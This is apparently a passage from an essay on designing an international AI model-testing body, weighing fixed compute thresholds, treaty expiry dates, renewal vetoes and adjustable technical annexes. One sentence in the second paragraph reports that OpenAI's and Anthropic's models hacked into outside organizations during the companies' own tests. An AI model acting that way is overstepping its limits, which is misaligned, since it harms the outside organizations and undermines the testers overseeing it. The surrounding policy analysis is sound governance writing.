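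Some of that fall comes from cheaper chips, and the rest from better methods that need fewer operations. Suppose better methods alone cut the number of operations about threefold every two years. A model that takes 10²⁵ operations when the founders sign the treaty would take about 6 × 10²³ five years later. A threshold that stayed at 10²⁵ would miss models with the abilities the founders meant to test.

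A list of dangers in a treaty would also become outdated. In 2026, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models hacked into outside organizations during the companies' own tests. A treaty that told the testing body to check models for dangerous abilities before release would have given it no clear role in these incidents.

Governments also change treaties far more slowly than companies train models. They took three years to negotiate the Kyoto Protocol on climate change and another eight to bring it into force, according to *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*. In 1947, 19 countries agreed on tariff cuts in 8 months, but the trade talks that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months.

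On this view, an expiry date makes things worse because it lets any large state threaten safety by blocking the body's renewal. The United States or China could refuse to renew the body until the tests became easier for its companies. If the talks failed, the body would close, perhaps just when models were most dangerous. Members can eventually cut back a testing body that has grown too large, but they can't undo a pandemic that someone started with help from an untested model.

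One reply is to have the treaty fix the testing body's purpose, its powers over companies and what it may never do, while leaving the technical parameters easier to change. An annex would contain the threshold, the test methods and the list of dangers, and members could change it by a qualified majority. The Chemical Weapons Convention already works somewhat like this, with an easier procedure for technical changes than for amendments.

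Staff or members might change the body's real power by adjusting a parameter. Sixteen high-end chips can perform 10²² operations in about a week, so a threshold that low would subject university labs to the same tests as the largest companies. The founders should therefore cap how far the threshold can move. At the pace assumed above, a threshold that could move tenfold in either direction per term could keep up with better methods for four years. If the number of operations needed fell tenfold every two years, it could keep up for only two. A five-year term would be too long for a tenfold cap in either case, so the founders would need a shorter term or a wider cap.

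They could also define the threshold by rank, for example by testing only the twenty most capable models each year. That definition would not go out of date, and the workload would stay constant. But if fifty models could help design a pathogen, at least thirty of them would go untested.

The veto over renewal comes mostly from the voting rule, and renewal by majority removes it. A large state could still threaten to leave or to forbid its companies to cooperate, but it could do the same to a permanent body at any time, though an expiry date gives the threat a deadline. An expiry date also obliges members to reopen the mandate, which gives people who fear that the mandate will become outdated some reason to want one.

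The objection is harder to answer when it concerns the body's powers. If the testing body found a model that could help start a pandemic, it could only publish the result, which may well be too little. This is a good argument for members to vote openly for a stronger body, but a poor one for wording so loose that the staff could expand its powers themselves. National institutes that had kept their staff could respond to a new danger while the members were still arguing about the annex.

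An adjustable annex would be less useful if AI stopped depending on large training runs. Scher and colleagues warn that a new approach needing fewer specialized chips would probably force members to update their agreement and could make enforcement much harder. The testing body's members would then have to negotiate a new way of deciding which models to test, whether or not their treaty had an expiry date.
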